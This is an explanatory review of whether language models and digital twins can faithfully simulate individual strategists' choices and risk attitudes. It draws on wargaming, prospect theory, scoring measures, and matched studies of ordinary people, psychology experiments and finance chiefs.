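# Can language models faithfully simulate particular human strategists and their risk attitudes?

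## What it would mean to simulate a strategist faithfully

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. To make it answer as a general, a president or a national security adviser, a user gives it a persona prompt, which is an instruction to respond as a described or named person. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) used a short prompt that began "Pretend you are an agent with this following persona" and added a one-paragraph biography. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer one, with about 128,000 characters of one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The target person is the real individual whom the model has to imitate. A digital twin is a model that has one real person's data and that researchers test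 against that same person's answers or decisions. Governments have a stake in how well such imitation works. The CIA, for example, has built a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The Star, 2025).

Much of the evidence on simulated strategists comes from wargames, which are structured exercises in which players make decisions in an unfolding conflict or crisis without moving any real forces. The US Naval Postgraduate School quotes a 1990 definition by the wargame designer Peter Perla, in which the players' decisions change the course of events and those events change what the players decide next. NATO's wargaming handbook also lists friction, which the game's mechanics introduce. Language models now play in these exercises. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and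 colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people play open-ended wargames alongside or against simulated personas.

An escalation ladder ranks the moves open to the players from mild to catastrophic. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known one in 1965, with 44 rungs from an "ostensible crisis" up to all-out nuclear war. A researcher can use a shorter ladder to turn a player's choice into a number, with a diplomatic protest near the bottom, a blockade in the middle and a nuclear strike at the top. Escalation means any move that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict, but scope is hard to rank on a ladder because a war can spread to a second region without anyone using a heavier weapon.

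### Five things a simulation can get right

A strategist's vocabulary, tone, favourite analogies and publicly stated doctrine are probably the easiest things to imitate, but a convincing paragraph in a general's style is weak evidence about what the general would order. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in one of the models they tested, Llama-3-8B, which classed 94.5% of female personas as risk-averse and only 24.5% of male ones. When the same model chose between gambles and sure sums as those personas, the risk attitudes the researchers inferred from its choices barely differed between men and women. The models were small and date from 2024, and another language model had invented the personas, so the study could not test accuracy against a real person. Still, the result shows that a model can describe a character one way and choose differently when playing that character.

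A simulation can also match the average of a group. Fifty simulated admirals might prefer a blockade to an invasion in the same proportion as fifty real ones, which may be all that a planner needs. But that match is little help in predicting what one particular admiral would do. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) argues that even a model that mirrored human decision-making in a wargame would not capture how weird people are as individuals.

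Matching the individual's choices is a harder standard. A simulation has individual fidelity to the extent that it agrees with its own target person, rather than with the group's average. The direct test is to ask the person and the simulation the same questions and compare each pair of answers.

The individual's choices in situations he or she has never faced are even harder to simulate. A famous strategist's past decisions are in the books and articles the model was trained on. John F. Kennedy responded to the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 with a naval blockade, so a simulated Kennedy that chooses a blockade may only be repeating history. This problem, called hindsight leakage, occurs when a model uses knowledge of what happened after the moment it is meant to simulate.

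Tests on ordinary people suggest how hard the problem could be to fix. Peng and colleagues looked for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. Their digital twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, asked digital twins of survey respondents how many countries there are in Africa. The twins built on one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, whereas real respondents mostly have to guess. Zhang and Ma also told models which date to assume and what was happening in the COVID-19 pandemic at that time. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 across these versions of the prompt. This gives little reason to trust a line in the prompt such as "it is now October 1962", although it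 doesn't measure hindsight leakage directly. A cleaner test uses an invented crisis that the real strategist also responds to, or a real crisis that began after the model's training data end.

A simulation can match a strategist's choices without matching the reasoning behind them. Zhang and Ma draw on an old distinction in psychological testing between the process that produces an answer and the pattern that answers form, and they point out that different processes can produce similar answers. For example, two advisers might both recommend a blockade, one because he expects the adversary to back down and the other because he wants time to prepare an invasion. Their advice is the same until a report arrives that the adversary will run the blockade, and then it differs. A simulation that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is therefore likely to fail when the facts change, which is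 when a user would most want it. Reading the model's written rationale is not enough to check its reasoning, since the rationale may have little to do with what determined the choice. A more informative test is to change one fact at a time and see whether the simulation and the person change their answers at the same points.

### Risk attitude

The trait of most interest in a strategist is risk attitude, which is how strongly a person prefers or avoids a gamble compared with a sure outcome of the same expected value. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected value of 50. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For this gamble, a risk-neutral person has a certainty equivalent of 50, a risk-averse person a lower one, and a risk-seeking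 person a higher one.

Expected utility theory explains such differences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each consequence. On that theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, a decision-maker ought to maximise expected utility. In a worked example from Fight Finance's *Risk aversion and certainty equivalents*, a poor student's utility equals the square root of money. The expected utility of the coin flip is

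½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5

and the sure sum with a utility of 5 is 5² = 25. The student should therefore take a sure 30 over the flip, although the flip is worth 50 on average. If utility were instead the square of money, the certainty equivalent would be about 71, and the same person would turn down a sure 60.

People are poor at naming their own certainty equivalents, so researchers usually infer them from choices. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) showed 25 graduate students a gamble and seven sure amounts, and asked them to state their preference between the gamble and each amount. They then repeated this with seven amounts spaced more closely around the point where the student switched. Liu and colleagues adapted the method for language models. They asked a persona-prompted model to choose between a gamble and each of seven sure sums between $100 and $200. The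 gamble offered a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, for an expected value of $130. If the model accepts a sure $141.42 but rejects $125.99, its certainty equivalent is between those two amounts.

Real choices depart from expected utility theory in a way that matters a great deal in a crisis. Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people do choose, measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the present state of affairs. For their students the typical value function was

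v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain. When the students were asked how much they would need to win to accept an even chance of losing $100, their median answer was $202.

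A person might also face a choice between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70.4. A loss of 100 has a value of about −129.5, and half of that is −64.7. The gamble is less painful, so the person gambles, although the expected loss is 50 either way. This result comes from the exponent, which makes the second 50 hurt less than the first. Loss aversion does not cause it, since the factor 2.25 multiplies both sides.

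The full theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With the students' typical δ of 0.69 for losses, an even chance carries a weight of only about 0.45, and the gamble becomes as bad as a sure loss of about 41. Tversky and Kahneman measured a median of 42. For the same gamble with gains in place of losses, the median was 36. So the typical student was cautious about gains but took risks to avoid losses. This pattern reversed at long odds. The students valued a 5% chance of winning 100 at 14, well above its expected value of 5, and would have paid 8 to be rid of a 5% chance of losing 100.

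Describing the same choice as losses instead of gains can make a person accept more risk, which is called the framing effect. A president who regards an occupied province as still his own will see a ceasefire on present lines as a sure loss. A successor who has accepted the loss of the province may see the same ceasefire as a gain, and has less reason to gamble on another offensive. To simulate either leader, a model needs his reference point as well as his general level of boldness. It also has to reproduce the framing effect. None of the digital twins that Zhang and Ma built on DeepSeek models did so; they stayed risk-averse whether the choice described gains or losses.

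A strategist may not have a single risk attitude. Tversky and Kahneman found low correlations between students' responses to different kinds of gamble, and concluded that there is "no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking", even though all the gambles were for money. A commander can be careless with his own reputation and very careful with soldiers' lives, or the reverse. Results from gambles for money may not carry over to other stakes, so a test of a simulated commander should use the stakes that matter, for example by offering a choice between a plan in which 200 people will certainly die and one with an even chance that 400 or none will.

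### Scoring a simulation against real people

Suppose five strategists take a test of risk acceptance on a scale from 0 to 100 and score 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. A simulation of them, in the same order, gives 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. How well the simulation did depends on the measure. The table compares it with three other hypothetical simulations.

| Simulation | Scores | Average | Accuracy | Correlation | Explained variance | Dispersion ratio |
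|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Same answer for all | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0.84 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 80, 60, 50, 40, 20 | 50 | 0.68 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Ten points too bold | 30, 50, 60, 70, 90 | 60 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Accuracy here, as in Peng and colleagues, is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the simulation's, as a fraction of the scale's length. It is not the percentage of correct answers. An accuracy figure means little without the score of a simulation that has no information about the person. A simulation that answers 50 for every strategist scores 0.84, and random answers scored 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' data.

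Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether people who score higher in reality also score higher in the simulation. The compressed simulation ranks people in exactly the right order, so its correlation is 0.99. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a test of how well models mimic individual survey respondents, uses correlation alongside accuracy because accuracy can't show whether the ranking is correct when all the simulated answers are close to the human average.

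The dispersion ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by the standard deviation of the real people's answers. A ratio below 1 means the simulation makes people too alike. The real scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the compressed ones about 1.4, which gives a ratio of 0.07. The gap between the most cautious and the boldest strategist has shrunk from 60 points to 4, and a user who read the five simulated scores would reasonably conclude that it hardly matters who is in command.

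Explained variance is the share of the differences between people that the simulation accounts for, and the two ways of calculating it can give very different results. The square of the correlation, 0.98 for the compressed simulation, is the share explained after the simulated scores are rescaled to match the spread of the real ones. Multiplying each simulated score's distance from 50 by 14 gives 22, 36, 50, 64 and 78, which are close to the real scores. The figure in the table, 0.14, uses the simulated scores at face value. The factor of 14 comes from the real scores, so a researcher can find it for a panel of serving officers who agree to take the test. Nobody can find it for a hostile head of state, so the face-value figure is the relevant one in that case.

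The way a correlation is calculated also matters. Peng and colleagues calculate theirs across people for each question, and note that an earlier and much more favourable study of digital twins calculated its own across questions for each person. Nearly every strategist regards sanctions as safer than an invasion, so a simulation that contains only that common knowledge will correlate well across questions with all of them, even though it cannot distinguish one strategist from another.

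A low average error can hide large errors for people at the extremes. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, and reported the error separately for people at the bottom, in the middle and at the top of each trait. Given the users' posts, GPT-4 missed their scores for openness to experience by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will have a low average error. Two smaller models that saw no posts had an average error of only 0.47. People who rise to command armies or governments may well have unusual attitudes to risk, and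 if so, an average error is least informative for them.

Even a faithful simulation is unlikely to score perfectly, because people's own answers vary. When Tversky and Kahneman gave their students the same gambles again in a later session, the two sets of certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average. If the remainder is noise, a flawless simulation of each student's stable attitude would correlate with the answers from a single session at about 0.74, the square root of 0.55. Averaging over many questions raises that limit, so a fair test of a simulated strategist needs many questions. It also needs a second round with the real strategist, to measure how well the first answers predict the second.

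### Aggressive and unfaithful simulations

We can judge how aggressive a simulation is from its moves alone, but to judge whether it is faithful we also need to know what the target person would have done. During the Cuban missile crisis, Curtis LeMay, the chief of staff of the US Air Force, pressed Kennedy to bomb the missile sites. A simulated LeMay that urges an air strike is therefore faithful as well as aggressive, while one that counsels patience would be wrong, even if its restraint is reassuring. If a simulated Kennedy chose the same air strike, that would count against the simulation, because Kennedy decided against one.

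Escalation bias is a tendency to escalate more than the relevant humans would in the same situation, so a count of escalations alone cannot show whether a simulation has it. Suppose simulated admirals fire first in 40 games out of 100. If real admirals with the same briefing also fire first in 40, the simulation has no bias on this point, but if they do so in 10, the bias is large. Even a simulation that matches the group's rate exactly can misrepresent every individual in it. For example, four in ten of the real admirals might always fire first and the others never, while every simulated admiral fires first in 40% of its games.

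The comparison is harder for a single historical leader, because the leader faced the crisis once and the simulation can run a thousand times. If a simulated Kennedy bombs Cuba in one run out of five, it is hard to say whether that is an error, since Kennedy seriously considered an air strike and might have ordered one under slightly different circumstances. His one recorded decision rules out a simulation that nearly always bombs, but little else. Living strategists can narrow the range of plausible simulations by answering further questions, but this isn't possible with leaders who have died or with foreign adversaries, who will not cooperate.

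In some wargames, escalation may come from the model's rulings rather than from the simulated player. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in open-ended games a language model can both play the actors and adjudicate the results. A simulated captain might order a warning shot, just as the real captain would, and the model acting as umpire might escalate the game by ruling that the shot sank a ship. To judge how faithfully the model simulates the captain, a researcher has to score the order to fire the warning shot and ignore the sinking.

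## Matched tests on ordinary people

The best evidence on how faithfully language models simulate individuals comes from ordinary people, because many of them will answer hours of research questions for a modest fee and few generals will agree to do so.

### Simulations built from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues paid 1,052 American adults $60 each to complete a two-hour spoken interview followed by surveys and experiments, and another $30 to repeat the surveys and experiments two weeks later. An AI interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, a programme of long interviews with Americans about their lives. The interviewer started with the person's life story, moved on to subjects such as arrests in the family and views on race, and generated its own follow-up questions.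 Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's transcript, told it to imitate them, and asked it the survey questions.

The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and its headline figure was 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this is not the share of answers that the simulations got right. It is their accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. Simulations that had only demographic details reached about 70% on the same measure. The 2026 version of the study ran the participants' 2024 data through a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, with these results:

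| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched | Personality traits (correlation) | Economic games (average error, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% | – | 0.39 |
| Most common or average answer for everyone | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
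| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Dividing by people's own consistency allows for the natural variation in their answers, but it makes weak methods look good. On this measure the best simulation scores 92%, while giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about individuals. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap a simulation closes between the raw accuracy of the most common answer (59.3%) and people's own consistency (79.5%). Simulations based on demographics close about 5% of that gap, those based on the interview close half, and those based on both the interview and surveys close two thirds. Detailed data about each person therefore helped a great deal in predicting attitudes.

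Some of the gain came from questions that people had already answered, directly or indirectly, in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, and they never showed the model a person's answer to the question it had to predict. Even so, they estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Interview length mattered less, since deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

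The simulated people also differed more from one another when the simulations had more information. The dispersion ratio rose from 0.70 with demographics alone to 0.87 with the interview and surveys. A further check on 200 participants compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics alone agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with their own target person 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys, they agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the target person 73% of the time.

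None of this carried over to the economic games, which participants played for real money. These included the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum with another, and the trust game, where a player hands over money in the hope that the partner will return some of it. No prompted simulation came meaningfully closer to people's choices than the group average did. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21, while the group average was off by 0.28, so there was some room to improve on the average.

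Park and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call hyper-rationality, meaning that the simulations' choices were closer than people's to the choice that earns the most money. They also suggest that an interview may reveal people's self-image and stated values without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, speeches and memoirs may be a poor basis for simulating strategists, because they are self-reports too. Training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' choices in the same games reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

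Three of the authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected the data before founding it, but the interviews are not public.

### Twins built from 500 answers

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead, and published the data. Over four sessions in early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions on their background, personality, knowledge and economic preferences, and took part in 16 classic experiments on judgement. The researchers held back the experiments and a pricing study, and built a digital twin of each person from the remaining answers. Twins based on GPT-4.1-mini reached an accuracy of 71.7%, which is 88% of the 81.7% that people achieved when they answered again. Random answers would have reached 72% of that human score. The study did not test twins built from demographics alone.

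Peng and colleagues made that comparison by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and asking their twins the same questions. This time the twins were based on GPT-4.1.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
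| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over the demographic facts alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. They improved the ranking of people, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variance between people, even after rescaling. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they simulated, the reverse of what Park and colleagues found with rich data.

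A better model might not have fixed this. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the highest correlation of any set-up, at 0.232. They then gave the 500 answers to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, and trained it on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. So the 500 answers probably contain only limited information about how someone will respond to an unrelated question.

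The relevance of the information given to the model seems to explain much of the gap between the two projects. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from an interview about life and society, or from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues chose subjects that the original questionnaire had not covered. The newer model in Park and colleagues' 2026 version may also account for some of the difference. Zhang and Ma tested relevance directly by varying the information that twins received before filling in a personality questionnaire. Twins with only the most relevant answers did nearly as well as twins with all the information, and twins with only demographics did much worse. A short record of how a strategist handled earlier crises may therefore help a model simulate him more than a long biography would.

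Peng and colleagues' twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views than for people on the far left or far right, a concern for anyone simulating a radical leader.

### People who are too consistent

A simulation can get each answer roughly right but still get the relations between answers wrong. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five, because answers to certain questions tend to rise and fall together. Zhang and Ma checked whether the answers of digital twins form the same groups, and whether each answer is as strongly tied to its group as it is in people. Twins based on one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the five groups in the main questionnaire whatever information they were given, and most of the others did so in part. Every model failed the second check. For more than half of the questions, the strength of the tie differed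 significantly from that in people, and it was often too strong.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in attitudes. The average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among real people, 0.36 in the demographic simulations and still 0.21 in the richest ones. Simulated people's attitudes are more closely linked than real people's, so a simulated commander would tend to be consistently reckless or consistently careful, even if the real one varies.

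Real answers from part of the sample can correct some of these errors. Zhang and Ma used such answers to adjust the twins' average answer to each question. This made the averages accurate but hardly improved how well the twins' answers distinguished one person from another.

### Risky choices

Toubia and colleagues gave their digital twins unusually direct information about risk. Each prompt included the person's answers to three questions that measure risk aversion and four that measure loss aversion. The risk-aversion coefficients ranged from −0.67 to 0.83, so the group included both risk-seeking and cautious people.

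One of the held-back experiments was the Allais problem. In its classic version, a person first chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice removes an 89% chance of $1 million from both options, leaving an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Under expected utility theory, a person should have the same preference in both cases, but many people choose the sure $1 million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second. Toubia and colleagues gave each participant one of the two forms. People were split, and their choices differed between the forms. Every twin took the safer option, which was consistent with the theory but did not reflect the differences in risk attitude described in the prompts.

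Caution doesn't fully describe the twins' choices, though. Another question offered a vaccine that has a 5% chance of killing the patient but prevents a flu with a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of people refused it, perhaps because a death caused by one's own decision feels worse than one caused by doing nothing. Only 4% of the twins refused, and the rates for five of the models that Zhang and Ma tested on the same data ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. In a task about guessing uncertain outcomes, all the twins used the best strategy, which is to bet on the likelier outcome every time, compared with about 30% of people. A simulated leader with this habit of choosing the better odds would lack a reluctance to act that many real leaders may share.

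The response to loss framing depended on the underlying model. Toubia and colleagues' twins showed the framing effect, as real people did, but Zhang and Ma's DeepSeek twins, built from the same people's data, did not. If changing the model can remove the effect from an entire simulated population, a simulated president's willingness to gamble after a defeat may reflect the model more than the president's own attitude to risk.

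People also tend to judge that risky things bring few benefits, as though a general dislike drove both judgements. This link was significant for three of four items in people, but for only one in Toubia and colleagues' twins. Zhang and Ma's Qwen 2.5 Max twins reversed it, rating riskier things as more beneficial. An adviser assessing an operation probably links the two judgements as other people do, so a twin that lacks or reverses this link would present the options differently.

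The closest test to the gambles that economists use is *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), which compared simulated lottery choices with those of human participants. It summarised each set of choices with a single number r, from the utility function

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

where r is 0 for a risk-neutral person and rises with risk aversion. (The poor student with square-root utility has an r of 0.5.) Both models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, were more risk-averse than the people, and o1-mini was the closer of the two. These models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may no longer hold.

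All of these tests involved members of the public. Results could differ for professionals, such as the chief financial officers for whom other researchers have built digital twins, or for persona prompts that specify a risk attitude directly.

### Sequences of actions

A crisis calls for a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests models on series of actions with BehaviorChain, a benchmark built from novels and biographies. It follows 1,001 characters and real people through 15,846 actions, in chains of 10 to 20. At each step the model receives a profile, the story so far and the current situation, and picks the person's next action from four options. A language model generated the three wrong options, each meant to express a different personality trait from the right one.

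The best of the ten models, Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly 57% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 56% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Both did better on real people, at 62% and 60%, than on fictional ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to clearer causes and effects in biographies, but the models may also have read about these lives in training, which could have raised their scores. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

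Li and colleagues also report a snowball effect, in which early errors lead to more errors later. This would be a serious problem in a long wargame. But as they describe the multiple-choice task, the model saw the person's true earlier actions at every step, so one mistake could not cause the next. The pattern may arise partly because some characters are harder to predict than others. In a second task, the models wrote the next action themselves, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 47%. Another language model judged whether each action suited the character and the situation, so this score measures plausibility more than agreement with what the person did.

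People are not very good at such tasks either. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick a person's real reply or remark from four candidates. On a subset that human judges also tried, the judges' majority vote was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 60%.

### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can train a model on what people did instead of describing a person in a prompt. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. Centaur is trained to predict a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything that participant has done so far.

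Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the person's actual choice, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models, which included one based on prospect theory, in all but one experiment.

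Later tests moved away from the training data in stages. In a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). In a gambling task restructured to include a third option, it scored 0.42 against 0.98. It also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which was left out of its training. This is a wide range of tests by the standards of psychology, but all of them were laboratory experiments with a fixed set of responses.

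*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) questions what Centaur learned, because predicting a person's next choice is different from producing a whole series of choices unaided. Suppose a player keeps choosing the better of two slot machines, and halfway through the machines swap their odds. A model that always predicts the player's previous choice will be right on nearly every turn, missing only when the player switches, but when it plays alone it will never switch. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in such a task better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a card-sorting test outside its training, a specialised model beat it at both prediction and unaided play.

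The two teams disagree about one task, in which players can explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur alone on it and found human-like rewards and exploration. Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour hardly changed with the number of turns left. Both could be right, since a model can match people's overall scores without matching their pattern of behaviour. The criticism matters for crisis simulation either way, because the decisions of most interest are those where a leader changes course.

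A second criticism is that Centaur relies too little on the task instructions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the psychological models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. On the four tasks they tested, Centaur largely ignored the order and still beat the psychological models. Given only the list of past choices, it beat them on two tasks. Part of its success therefore comes from patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but a model whose predictions barely change when the rules change is a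 poor guide to how someone would react to a new situation.

Centaur can still be useful close to its training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both developers and critics of Centaur, used AI agents to search for theories of how people choose between two products. The agents worked only from Centaur's simulated choices, and the paper then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The best theory had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for the better of two standard theories and 0.018 for theories derived from the human data. The paper explains that Centaur only had to be accurate enough to show which of two theories was better. It recommends switching to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training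 data.

That success was about people in general. The most direct evidence on individual fidelity is a side test in which Peng and colleagues built their digital twins on Centaur instead of GPT. The Centaur twins did worse, although Peng and colleagues note that the older Llama model underneath Centaur, or the format of their questions, may explain the result. Much of Centaur's information about an individual comes from that person's repeated choices in the same task, but a head of state may face only one or two nuclear crises in a career.

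## Matched tests on finance chiefs, central bankers and legislators

Chief financial officers, central bankers and legislators resemble strategists more than survey volunteers do. They make important decisions for a living, usually with incomplete information, and they leave records that researchers can compare with a simulation's answers.

### Finance chiefs

Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks survey chief financial officers (CFOs) every quarter about their expectations for the economy and their own companies. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) used the survey to build digital twins of the respondents from public companies. Respondents rate their optimism about the US economy on a scale from 0 to 100. For each of the 6,075 ratings that the public-company CFOs gave between 2002 and 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to answer as that CFO on the same date.

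Each prompt included a cutoff date and a profile of up to 12 facts, such as the CFO's name, company, industry, revenue and headquarters. If the CFO had taken the survey in the previous three years, the prompt also included up to 12 earlier scores, their average, and the model's own earlier forecasts for that person. In a sample prompt dated 15 February 2024, the CFO had given scores of 55, 58 and 60 during 2023. GPT-5.4 was instructed to treat this record as a strong guide to the CFO's usual score unless new information clearly pointed elsewhere. The model could search the web but had to ignore everything after the cutoff date.

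The CFOs' individual answers have never been public, so GPT-5.4 could not have learned them in training. But it had learned what later happened to the economy, which could have influenced its answers. Graham and colleagues checked this with the early 2020 survey, sent out a few weeks before the pandemic caused an economic collapse. With a cutoff of 14 February 2020, the twins, like the real CFOs, were no less optimistic than in the preceding quarters. This is reassuring, but it covers only one quarter and one very obvious shock. A model could pass this test and still use hindsight about smaller events.

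Accuracy depended heavily on how many earlier answers the prompt contained:

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Number of survey answers | Explained variance after rescaling | Explained variance at face value (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,237 | 10% | −20% |
| One to three | 2,236 | 33% | 19% |
| More than three | 1,602 | 49% | 43% |

Graham and colleagues report the rescaled figures. The face-value figures follow from the slopes of the lines that they fitted to the scores. If r is the correlation and s is the dispersion ratio across all quarters together, then

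explained variance at face value ≤ 2rs − s²

For CFOs with more than three earlier answers, r is 0.70 and s is 0.95, which gives 0.43. The true figure is lower if the twins' average differs from the CFOs'. A negative figure means the twins did worse than predicting the group's average for everyone. Over the whole sample, the twins explain 27% of the variance after rescaling but only about 7% without it.

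The twins of first-time respondents were also far too alike. Within a quarter, their dispersion ratio averaged 0.26, compared with 0.90 for the twins of people with a record. The first group's scores did vary between quarters, so much of the 10% in the table probably reflects information the model had about the economy at the time. The profile apparently provided little information about how one CFO differed from another.

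CFOs who answer the survey regularly may be easier to predict for other reasons, so Graham and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the same 3,594 answers:

| Information in the prompt | Explained variance after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Profile | 9.5% |
| Web search | 9.5% |
| Profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Earlier answers | 30.8% |
| Earlier answers and profile | 35.7% |
| Earlier answers, profile and web search | 37.5% |

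The CFO's own record improved the simulation about three times as much as everything else combined. Combining twelve facts about the CFO and the company with whatever the model could find online about both did no better than using either source alone. Simulations of ordinary people likewise improved much more with interviews and earlier answers than with demographic facts.

A twin could do well by repeating the CFO's usual answer, so Graham and colleagues tested whether it did more than that. Among CFOs who had also answered in the previous quarter, the twin's score predicted the new answer even after the researchers controlled for the previous one. In a stricter test, they removed each company's long-run average and everything that CFOs had in common in a given quarter. When a twin's score was 10 points higher, the real answer was then 2.8 points higher on average. The twins therefore tracked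 changes in an individual's outlook, but only weakly. Graham and colleagues do not report how well the average of a CFO's earlier answers, which was already in the prompt, would have predicted the next one by itself, so it is unclear how much the language model improves on that average.

The results were similar for the CFOs' optimism about their own companies, where the twins explained 24% of the variance after rescaling. They explained 7% for expected revenue growth, which is more volatile. The open model Gemma 4 did about as well as GPT-5.4 on the main question without any web search, so the findings do not depend on one company's model.

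However, optimism is different from risk attitude. An optimist assigns higher probabilities to good outcomes, but two people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about a gamble because their risk attitudes differ. Two CFOs might both rate the economy at 70, yet one might borrow heavily to expand while the other builds up cash. The study does not test whether their twins would differ in the same way.

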